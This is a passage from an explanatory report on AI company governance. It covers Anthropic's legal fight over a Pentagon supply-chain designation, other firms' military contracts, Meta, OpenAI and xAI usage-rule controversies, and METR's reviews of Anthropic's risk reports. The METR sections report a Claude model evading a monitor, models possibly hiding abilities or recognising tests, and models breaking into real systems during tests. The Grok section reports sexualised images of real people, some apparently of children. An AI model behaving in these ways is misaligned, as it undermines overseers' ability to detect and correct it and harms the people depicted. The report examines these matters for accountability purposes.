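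Anthropic's staff cannot change a model after delivering it, but they train its replacement, so the company has the most power over a military customer between versions. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before using it, which limits what Anthropic could change without their noticing. Lin noted that the government had not explained why those tests would miss a hidden bias. The judges in the other case were much more worried about what Anthropic could do through training.

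### Two courts and two laws

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The government then issued formal designations under two statutes. Anthropic challenged one in California and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), which has exclusive jurisdiction over such cases.

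On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Section 3252, the law at issue, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could reach into a deployed model and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company, partly because of its statements to the press. Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, which the First Amendment forbids, and had denied it a fair hearing. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

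The designation under the second law remained in effect. A week later, Michael wrote that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one.

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, began with the wording of the 2018 Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, or "otherwise manipulate" its design so as to "deny" its operation. Katsas rejected Anthropic's argument that words like "sabotage" show the Act is aimed at hostile actors. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique by a technology trade association, explains that he took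 "manipulate" to mean skilfully arrange or control, and "deny" to mean decline to grant. On that reading, a company can manipulate its own product even with good intentions.

Katsas reasoned that Anthropic could do this without access to deployed models because the Pentagon would need newer ones. At the hearing in May, he said that the AI everyone would need in three months would be totally different from the current kind, as reported in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic shapes each new version through training, so it could build its own limits into a model that the Pentagon would have to adopt to keep up. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design" in this way, as quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). He held that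 what Anthropic did mattered, "not why Anthropic does it".

Every developer has this power over its next model. Anthropic stood out because it had openly insisted on limits and refused to withdraw them. Under the majority's reading, a company's published limits can therefore be used as evidence that it is a security risk, while a company with the same technical power and no stated limits is not suspected. Judge Karen Henderson made a similar objection in dissent. She thought the Act covered deceptive and subversive acts, not "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would likewise have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk designation.

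The majority reasonably answered that the Pentagon can see a restriction in a contract and plan around it, but may not discover one that Anthropic has trained into a model until the model refuses an order. That worry would justify careful testing and perhaps a different supplier. It is a weaker reason to treat an American company like a saboteur when the government was also exploring how to use Claude Mythos.

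The two courts can both be right about the statutes, because section 3252, which Lin interpreted, is narrower than the statute before the D.C. Circuit. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading. The courts disagree about motive. Lin found that officials were punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, whereas the D.C. Circuit held that they had excluded the company for rejecting an essential contract term. Lin's main evidence was that the limits had been in force for two years without complaint and that the threats began only after the dispute became public.

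On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

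### OpenAI's agreement and its amendment

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work within hours of Hegseth's announcement. Altman announced it on the evening of 27 February and defended it publicly over the following days. OpenAI said the agreement respected three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. On paper, the first two were the limits that Anthropic had just lost its contract for insisting on.

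The published language of OpenAI's contract was more permissive than the summary. It let the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes, but barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control. Such a limit depends heavily on rules the customer writes, although OpenAI argued that the contract fixed those rules as they stood at signing. Anthropic had wanted limits that applied even to lawful uses.

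OpenAI relied more on technical and practical control. It said it would provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety software, and keep security-cleared engineers involved. If this works as described, OpenAI's staff can see and stop more than Anthropic's could. Their independence is harder to judge. A cleared engineer who objects to a use may be unable to describe it to colleagues who lack clearance, perhaps including the safety staff who would otherwise support the objection.

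Amodei attacked the arrangement in a memo to his employees, calling OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". *The Information* published the memo, and the government later cited it in court. Amodei had just lost the contract to a rival, so he was not neutral, but he knew better than most outsiders what the Pentagon had been prepared to sign.

OpenAI employees and members of the public objected that the surveillance limit was too weak. On 2 March, three days after the announcement, Altman said the company was amending the agreement to bar intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI said the Pentagon had also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a further change to the contract. Altman admitted that he had rushed the announcement and that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

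Objectors thus obtained a stricter clause within days, faster than most changes to published policy, but they did not stop the deal. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned on 7 March. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation. She objected mainly to the governance of the deal, because the company had announced it before defining its safeguards. There seems to be no public record of whether the Safety and Security Committee reviewed the agreement before Altman announced it, though the committee's remit was broad enough for it to have asked to do so.

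### Google's classified work

Google dropped its pledge against weapons work in 2025. In late April 2026, more than 600 of its employees asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, not to let the military use the company's AI for classified work. Almost immediately, *The Information* reported that Google had signed an agreement allowing the Pentagon to use its models for any lawful government purpose.

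The reported terms included a statement that the system was not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. They also denied Google any right to veto lawful operational decisions and required it to help adjust its safety settings when the government asked. If the report is accurate, Google can object to a use but has agreed not to prevent it.

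Google has not disclosed who approved the terms. The employees' letter led to no visible change, unlike the protests of 2018. The market for military AI was new then, and Google could easily do without it. By 2026, its main competitors were already selling to the same customer.

Some employees sought influence outside their companies. Staff from OpenAI and Google, who could not vote on their own employers' contracts, filed a brief in a personal capacity to support Anthropic, a direct competitor, and try to protect its right to refuse a contract.

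| Company | Stated limits on military use | Means of enforcement | Who settled the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans | Contract; influence over later models through training | Amodei negotiated, with Heck at the decisive meeting |
| OpenAI | No intentional domestic surveillance; autonomous weapons limited by law and Pentagon policy | Contract, cloud-only access, its own safety software, cleared engineers | Altman announced and amended the deal; other approvers not disclosed |
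| Google (reported) | Not intended for mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight | No veto over lawful operations | Not disclosed |

### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

The Pentagon's case rests on democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, Congress can forbid a use of AI, and courts can stop an illegal one, but nobody elected Amodei. A supplier that can decide which lawful operations its product supports helps set military policy without answering for the results. Soldiers also need to know that a tool will work. Katsas thought Hegseth was entitled to make "a clean break" rather than investigate every possible use of Claude by every contractor.

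Anthropic accepted much of this. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and its lawyer told the appeals court that the government could choose not to buy a model that failed to meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic claimed the right to decline a sale, which businesses ordinarily have, and the right to warn that its product was not fit for a purpose. Exercising these rights does not set military policy, just as a manufacturer does not set aviation policy by refusing to certify a part for use in aircraft.

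The comparison helps more when the customer has alternatives. In its March complaint, Anthropic described Claude as the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. As long as that was true, refusing a use came close to vetoing it. Once OpenAI and Google had agreed to supply similar models, Anthropic's refusal mainly determined which company got the business. Competition therefore makes a supplier's right to refuse easier to defend on democratic grounds, but it also makes a refusal less likely to prevent the use.

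Only a law could keep both limits in force whichever company supplied the model. Anthropic's argument about surveillance also suggests a law is needed, since it rests on a gap in existing law. Until Congress fills that gap, the limits depend on the Pentagon and on chief executives who are willing to lose its business. If the full D.C. Circuit leaves the September ruling in place, a supplier that insists on a limit will also risk losing the right to sell to other defence contractors, and some will not ask for one.

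## Leaked documents and press reports on everyday usage rules: product, legal and policy staff

Product, legal and policy staff write most of the rules on everyday matters such as flirting, gun questions and edited photographs. These rules fall outside the safety frameworks, and there are too many for a chief executive to handle personally, as Amodei and Altman did with the Pentagon's terms. Companies seldom publish the detailed versions, so outsiders learn about them mainly from leaked documents, people who talk to reporters, and messages that have to be handed over in lawsuits.

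### Meta's rulebook for chatbots

In August 2025 Horwitz, a Reuters reporter, described an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Staff and contractors who built and trained the company's chatbots used it to decide which replies were acceptable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it.

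The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". A bot could compliment a child's looks, but it could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Despite a general ban on hate speech, it could write a paragraph arguing that black people are less intelligent than white people. It could invent a story about a living person if it added a disclaimer. If a user asked for a topless picture of Taylor Swift, the bot could instead offer a picture of her holding an enormous fish.

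Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, but its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages about children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". Somebody had considered these cases closely enough to set a cutoff at age 13, though a document this long can easily contain mistakes. The approving staff either read the passages and accepted them or signed off without reading them carefully. In the second case, the contractors who rated individual replies were following a policy that nobody senior had really chosen.

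Meta withdrew the passages after Horwitz asked about them and before the article appeared. Senator Edward Markey's office later complained in a letter to the company that it had not revised its rules until Reuters made them public. The complaint is slightly unfair about the timing, but a reporter's questions do seem to have prompted a change that internal review had not. Meta left other passages that Horwitz had flagged unchanged, and it declined to share the new version. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, found the secrecy understandable but frustrating, because such documents are among the best descriptions of how these systems can be expected to behave.

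### What Zuckerberg decided

The rulebook lists the departments that approved it, but not who settled their disagreements. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta over sexual harm to children on its platforms and obtained staff emails and messages that give part of the answer. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) quotes a selection that became public on 26 January. Those quoted date from early 2024, when Meta was releasing chatbots designed as companions.

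That January, Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that romantic characters under 18 for adult users were not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed. Mark Zuckerberg seems to have supported them. A colleague reported in February that Zuckerberg wanted to keep adults away from such characters and to block explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers.

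On other points Mark Zuckerberg apparently favoured looser rules than his staff. Notes of a meeting on 20 February record that he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have racier conversations. In March two employees discussed his rejection of parental controls. One wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for a way to turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the generative AI group had resisted, "stating Mark decision". Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, also thought the approach to sexualised companions was unwise, and asked whether Meta really wanted its products to be known for that.

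Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages the state cited, so the evidence of his views comes from employees. On parental controls, it comes from product leaders who had an interest in ending the argument, and invoking the boss is an easy way to win a dispute. Nobody in the messages that Reuters quotes checked with Zuckerberg, whereas Mira Murati at OpenAI did check what Altman had told her about GPT-4 Turbo.

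Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking" and argued that the same documents show Zuckerberg "giving the direction" that younger users should not have explicit chatbots. Meta therefore accepts that its chief executive made rules at this level of detail, and disputes only how permissive they were. If the employees were right about parental controls, Zuckerberg also overrode a recommendation from his safety staff, who had nobody to appeal to because he holds voting control of the company.

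Even a strict rule would not have been enough. *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots* reports that Damon McCoy, a New York University professor and expert witness at the New Mexico trial, testified that Meta's chatbots broke the company's content policies almost two-thirds of the time in its internal tests. Test prompts are not a sample of ordinary conversations, so the figure doesn't measure how often real teenagers received such replies. But it suggests that the engineers who trained the models and decided when they were good enough had at least as much influence as the people who wrote the rules. In January 2026 Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI companions until it had a new version.

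### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI had been considering sexual content since at least May 2024, when it published draft rules for its models' behaviour. Joanne Jang, a model lead who helped write them, told NPR that the company wanted to start a conversation about whether it should always ban erotic text and nude images. She ruled out deepfakes. The Information recalled that when an interviewer later asked Altman for a decision that was best for the world but not for winning, he answered that OpenAI had not put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT yet.

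On 14 October 2025 Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults, starting in December. He told critics that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world", according to Fortune (2025). His staff had no warning. *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, The Decoder's summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, adds that the post caused frustration inside the company, which had introduced an advisory council on users' wellbeing only hours earlier.

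That council discussed the plan in January 2026 and unanimously opposed it. Members feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get past the age checks. One member cited users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead, whereas the Safety Advisory Group gives its advice before a decision.

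Staff also had practical objections. OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages had at one point mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. At that rate, it would have let through about 12 million of the company's roughly 100 million weekly users under 18. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports OpenAI's reply that its system met industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. Employees also worried about compulsive use, and about blocking scenes of abuse while permitting other adult content.

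One of the objectors was Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy and so shaped the rules for ChatGPT's behaviour and their enforcement. OpenAI dismissed her early in 2026, citing an allegation of discrimination, and said the dismissal had nothing to do with any concerns she had raised. She called the allegation "absolutely false", according to TechRadar. Outsiders cannot determine which account is right, but her dismissal removed the person best placed to insist on stricter rules while the company was still debating them.

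OpenAI delayed the launch from December to the first quarter of 2026, then postponed it again in early March without setting a date. On 25 March the *Financial Times* reported that the company had shelved the plan. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to pushback from all three groups, and Business Today (2026) mentions an internal debate about scrapping the feature entirely. OpenAI confirmed that the feature was on hold.

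"Revolt" may overstate what the objectors achieved. The council had objected by January and staff concerns were not new, but the company continued with its plans. By March it also had trouble training models that had previously avoided erotic material, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*, and investors were uneasy. In the same week it closed its video app, Sora, and *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) describes a wider effort to drop products that executives considered peripheral. Investors' unease may have been decisive, or Altman may have decided that the feature was no longer worth the trouble. OpenAI has not said who made the decision.

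### The account OpenAI did not report to the police

Some usage rules tell staff what to do about a dangerous customer. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. The company closed the account but did not contact the police. The authorities say that on 10 February 2026 she killed her mother, her half-brother and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. She had opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the killings.

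The *Wall Street Journal* revealed that about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the police. Summaries of its reporting disagree about who decided not to. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* attributes the decision to management, while Fortune (2026) attributes it to the group of staff. When other outlets condensed the *Journal*'s story, they lost the distinction between employees applying a rule and managers overriding a recommendation.

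In complaints filed on 2 September, lawyers for the victims gave a more specific account. They allege that the investigations team judged the threat credible and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. They say that the global affairs department, which handles public relations and politics under Chris Lehane, overruled the team, and that Altman ratified the decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the lawyers plead Lehane's part "on information and belief", the same wording that Florida's lawyers used about GPT-4o.

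Jason Kwon, now OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that it was "absolutely false" to say Lehane had been involved in the original decision. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that they set and apply the standards for referrals. Kwon is not neutral, since on his account the decision belonged to his own part of the company, but his claim is precise enough for the plaintiffs to test against emails and organisation charts. In the remarks Bond quotes, he didn't say who made the final decision or mention Altman.

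British Columbia sued on 21 September, alleging that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) notes that the province bases this claim on the whistleblowers who spoke to the *Journal*, so the suit does not appear to be independent corroboration. Sharma's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026) says that no court has tested any of the claims or held an AI company to a duty to warn the police. On 5 December, The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported that a California judge had ordered the chats published. They should help outsiders judge how alarming the account looked in June 2025, but not identify who decided not to report it.

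OpenAI had concluded that the account did not meet its test for an imminent threat. In late February 2026 the company told the Canadian government that it had made the criteria more flexible, so that staff could refer a user who had not discussed a target, a means and a time. It said it would have reported the account under the new criteria. In April, OpenAI still promised in its published description to notify the police of an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Nobody could have detected by comparing published policies that OpenAI had changed what staff needed to see before calling a threat imminent.

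Altman apologised to the town that month for the failure to alert the police. His letter is good evidence that he accepted responsibility on the company's behalf. It is weak evidence that he took part in the decision, because chief executives often apologise for things their staff did.

### Grok and pictures of real people

Insiders at xAI say chief executive Elon Musk pushed his staff to loosen limits. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, draws on documents and accounts from more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and X, the social network Musk also owns. Musk became a constant presence at xAI after leaving his government post in May 2025. Two people said he repeatedly used meetings to promote a new measure, "user active seconds", which counted how long people spent talking to the company's chatbot, Grok.

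The rules for the staff who trained Grok changed over the same months. xAI had told several teams to skip sexual material so that the model would not learn to produce it. Two people said teams had stopped doing this by summer, and one of them reported hearing that it was fine to label AI-made nude images. The company also released a flirtatious companion named Ani, which it instructed to be possessive and to expect the user's complete devotion. The reporters obtained and verified those instructions, so the evidence for them does not depend on anyone's memory.

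Few people were in a position to object. For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three employees, according to two of the sources. Safety staff at X repeatedly warned management that the image tools could produce illegal sexual pictures of children or celebrities, but they had trouble finding out which team at xAI to tell. Three senior people responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced their departures in early December. That month xAI built its editing tools into X, so anyone with an account could alter a photograph of a real person.

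Users quickly began asking Grok to undress people. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January 2026, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images" from Grok. He added that Grok would refuse illegal requests and the company fixed any failure immediately. His statement about images covers only naked ones, but many of the pictures showed people in bikinis or other revealing clothes.

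It is less certain how directly Musk caused this. The blog post *When AI Safety Teams Quit*, by Intelligibberish, repeats a report that Musk told staff he was "really unhappy" about restrictions on the image generator. *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?* (Ha, 2026) reports that a former employee told The Verge that Musk was working to make Grok "more unhinged". Ashley St. Clair, who is fighting Musk for custody of their son and was a target of the images, said he used to show her messages urging engineers to make Grok more "based". These accounts agree about his general aims, but none includes an order to let users undress real people. He may have demanded growth and fewer limits and left the consequences to a company that had assigned almost nobody to foresee them.

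xAI reversed course in stages. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported on 9 January that it had restricted the feature on X to paying subscribers, while the separate Grok app remained open to everyone. That weekend Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. On 14 January the company announced that the Grok account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

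Regulators in California and Britain opened investigations, and the European Commission announced its own after these changes. So xAI acted under the threat of penalties, before any of the three had issued a final order. It also, in effect, let each country's laws determine how strict its rule would be. X promised to stop users from creating such images where they were illegal, and Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans could still make them in the Grok app.

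### Which decisions leak

How much support each account has is easy to misjudge, because dozens of articles may rest on one newspaper's interviews.

| Decision | Power used | By whom | Independent support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta permits romantic talk with children | Setting a rule | Legal, public policy and engineering staff | The document itself, which Meta confirmed |
| Meta rejects parental controls | Override | Zuckerberg, according to employees | Staff messages in one court filing, all second-hand |
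| OpenAI announces adult mode | Rewriting a rule | Altman | His own posts |
| OpenAI dismisses its head of product policy | Removing a person | Not disclosed | Both sides accept that it happened and dispute why |
| OpenAI shelves adult mode | Reversing a planned change to a rule | Not disclosed | The company confirmed the outcome; two newspapers' sources, who may overlap, gave most of the reasons |
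| OpenAI does not report an account to the police | Applying a rule, or override | Disputed | The company confirmed the outcome; one newspaper's sources described the debate |
| xAI loosens Grok's sexual limits | Rewriting a rule | Musk, according to former staff | More than half a dozen insiders and some documents, in one newspaper; a former employee in another outlet |
| xAI restricts edits of real people | Rewriting a rule | Not disclosed | The company's own announcements |

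A leaked rulebook is stronger evidence than a source's account of events. Whoever gave Meta's standards to Reuters may have had a grievance, but that would not change what the document permitted. A source who describes a meeting can leave out the best argument on the other side. Messages from a lawsuit fall somewhere in between, because employees wrote them before the suit but the state's lawyers chose which ones to cite.

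Neither kind of leak reveals how often leaders overrule their staff. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company settles 1,000 questions about usage in a year and its leaders overrule the staff in 20 of them. If one override in ten becomes public, but only one in a thousand of the other decisions does, the press will learn of about

20 × 0.1 = 2 overrides and 980 × 0.001 ≈ 1 other decision.

Two-thirds of the decisions that outsiders hear about would then be overrides, although the company overrode its policy staff in only 2% of all decisions. Readers of the coverage would wrongly conclude that policy staff are powerless.

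Routine decisions to block a feature rarely become public. If a lawyer tells a product manager that a feature is too risky, it doesn't launch, so no user is harmed and no reporter asks about it. The Meta messages are unusual because they include a limit that child safety staff wanted and Zuckerberg apparently accepted, and it became public only through a lawsuit over other failures.

Leaks are also more likely to reveal decisions that turned out badly. Staff debated the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025, but the public heard nothing about it until after the shooting. Without the shooting, that debate would probably have stayed private, as would any others in which staff chose not to call the police and nothing followed. To judge whether the test was too strict, an outsider would need to know how many accounts looked equally alarming. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement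 referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for the number of referrals. The number could reflect caution after a tragedy, a rise in threats, or more users.

Fewer leaks from a company don't necessarily mean fewer disagreements among its staff. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counted two cases within six weeks in which Anthropic reported a user's conversations to the police, one of them involving alleged threats against its chief executive. He found no published threshold for reporting a user in either case. Anthropic's staff may agree about such cases, or they may argue as hard as OpenAI's did without talking to reporters.

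Better evidence would have to include routine cases. New Mexico has asked for a court-appointed monitor who could investigate Meta's internal systems, receive confidential reports from employees and publish regular findings for at least five years, according to Fortune (2026). Meta calls the state's demands misguided and too broad. OpenAI plans to begin publishing its own reports in early 2027. A count of police referrals would show little about who holds power there unless the company also disclosed how many referrals its investigators had recommended and how many of those their superiors had refused.

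## What outside reviewers and dissenting employees can see

An outsider who could read a company's internal files could count how often its leaders reject their staff's recommendations. The evaluator METR has probably come closest to that access. In 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports and investigated the Hugging Face breach for OpenAI. But its published reviews are mostly about how dangerous the models are, and show only indirectly who decided they were safe enough.

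### METR's verdict on Anthropic's misalignment case

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about it, noted that the company had raised its own estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the software that screens for chemical and biological misuse.

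The misalignment argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight steps. Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal. It then argues that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, that it would very likely have noticed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, and that misalignment confined to particular situations would also do little expected harm. The next two steps cover monitoring and other safeguards, which Anthropic expects would probably stop most of what remained. In the last two, it argues that it has considered the right threats and that nobody is likely to have made a model misaligned on purpose.

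METR responded on 20 October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers tended to agree that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Their agreement may not last long, because the next model will be more capable.

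They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Anthropic partly concedes this. It lists among the limitations of its analysis that models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

METR read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the 186-page public version. Those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The company may have had good reasons to withhold them, since a description of how a model evaded a monitor could help someone do it again. But the redactions gave readers of the public version too favourable a view of the monitoring, and the public learned of this only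 because an outsider had read both versions.

The review was lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report, so they could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence but could not check the evidence itself. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Its comments led METR to change some wording and improve a method, but not to change any conclusion. An unused veto can still make reviewers cautious, although the phrase "far from adequate" suggests these reviewers were not worried about being allowed to publish.

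### Who judges the evidence before a release

METR's review appeared 67 days after the Risk Report and 97 days after 15 July, the date of the models it assessed. Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer had already judged the evidence good enough and approved the report, so METR's criticism could influence only later decisions.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the first report's section on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development, three months after Anthropic had released the model. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the danger of AI speeding up research well before it could fully automate it.

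METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Some of the best evidence that the release was safe therefore came from the release itself, and Anthropic's leaders did not have it when they decided to release the model. METR expected the company to correct the public report, which suggests that outside review can improve the record even when it comes too late to affect the launch.

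METR reviewed one model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before its release. According to METR (2026), it relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an employee who tracks how well models do AI research. It also ran a few tests over ten business days. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. An evaluator in this position can spot a weak inference or a surprising score, but it depends on the company for most of the facts.

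Outside reviewers can also disagree with a company about whether a model has reached a threshold, which often determines what the rules require. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR had access to the private version of the report and a large amount of other internal data. METR and Anthropic could therefore reasonably disagree about the threshold despite having much the same evidence, and Anthropic's judgment was the one that counted.

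### Better access, with redactions

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team has six people, who get company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The company cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

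A company can still redact what an outside reviewer publishes. METR freely shared the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers must trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement, but METR found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

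How much a company hides seems to depend on the subject. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the danger of AI agents operating out of control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where METR noted otherwise, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. Information about how much a company's models speed up its research is a much more valuable secret.

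| METR's work on Anthropic | What METR used | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, before release (September 2026) | Mainly company data, with ten business days of testing | Could review and edit METR's summary |
| Misalignment review (October 2026) | The internal Risk Report only | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| Research acceleration (November 2026) | Private report and extensive internal data | Could redact; removed most of the most informative evidence |

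In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has there. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify someone who had lived with or dated the people under audit. Bank supervisors, to whom Amodei had compared embedded evaluators, work for the state, and a bank cannot ask them to leave.

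The objection about authority is right. The objection about independence fits less well with METR's published work, which includes two findings that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. Social ties may still affect which questions METR thinks to ask. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent and rules out any who own a stake in the company. Accenture, one of the firms Anthropic has chosen, is also a business partner that helps corporate customers adopt Claude.

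Preparing transcripts for outside reviewers can uncover incidents that a company's own search missed. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, it found a fourth incident in a set that the first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious.

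Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that auditors face a more basic obstacle, because they need claims they can check and AI companies rarely make structured claims about risk that evidence could clearly confirm or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that the model learned to do well on that benchmark during training. Until that changes, an auditor can confirm that someone exercised judgement before a launch but will struggle to establish whether that judgement was sound.

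### Ratings and expert surveys

Ratings cover more companies than METR can, but the raters have much less access. The best known is the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Its staff gather evidence on about three dozen indicators in six areas, and a panel of independent experts gives each company a letter grade in each area. The governance and accountability area, which is the most relevant to decision-making, covers a company's legal structure and how it treats whistleblowers.

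In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek each received a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to control far more powerful systems. These grades predate Anthropic's withdrawal of its commitment to pause and the military disputes of 2026.

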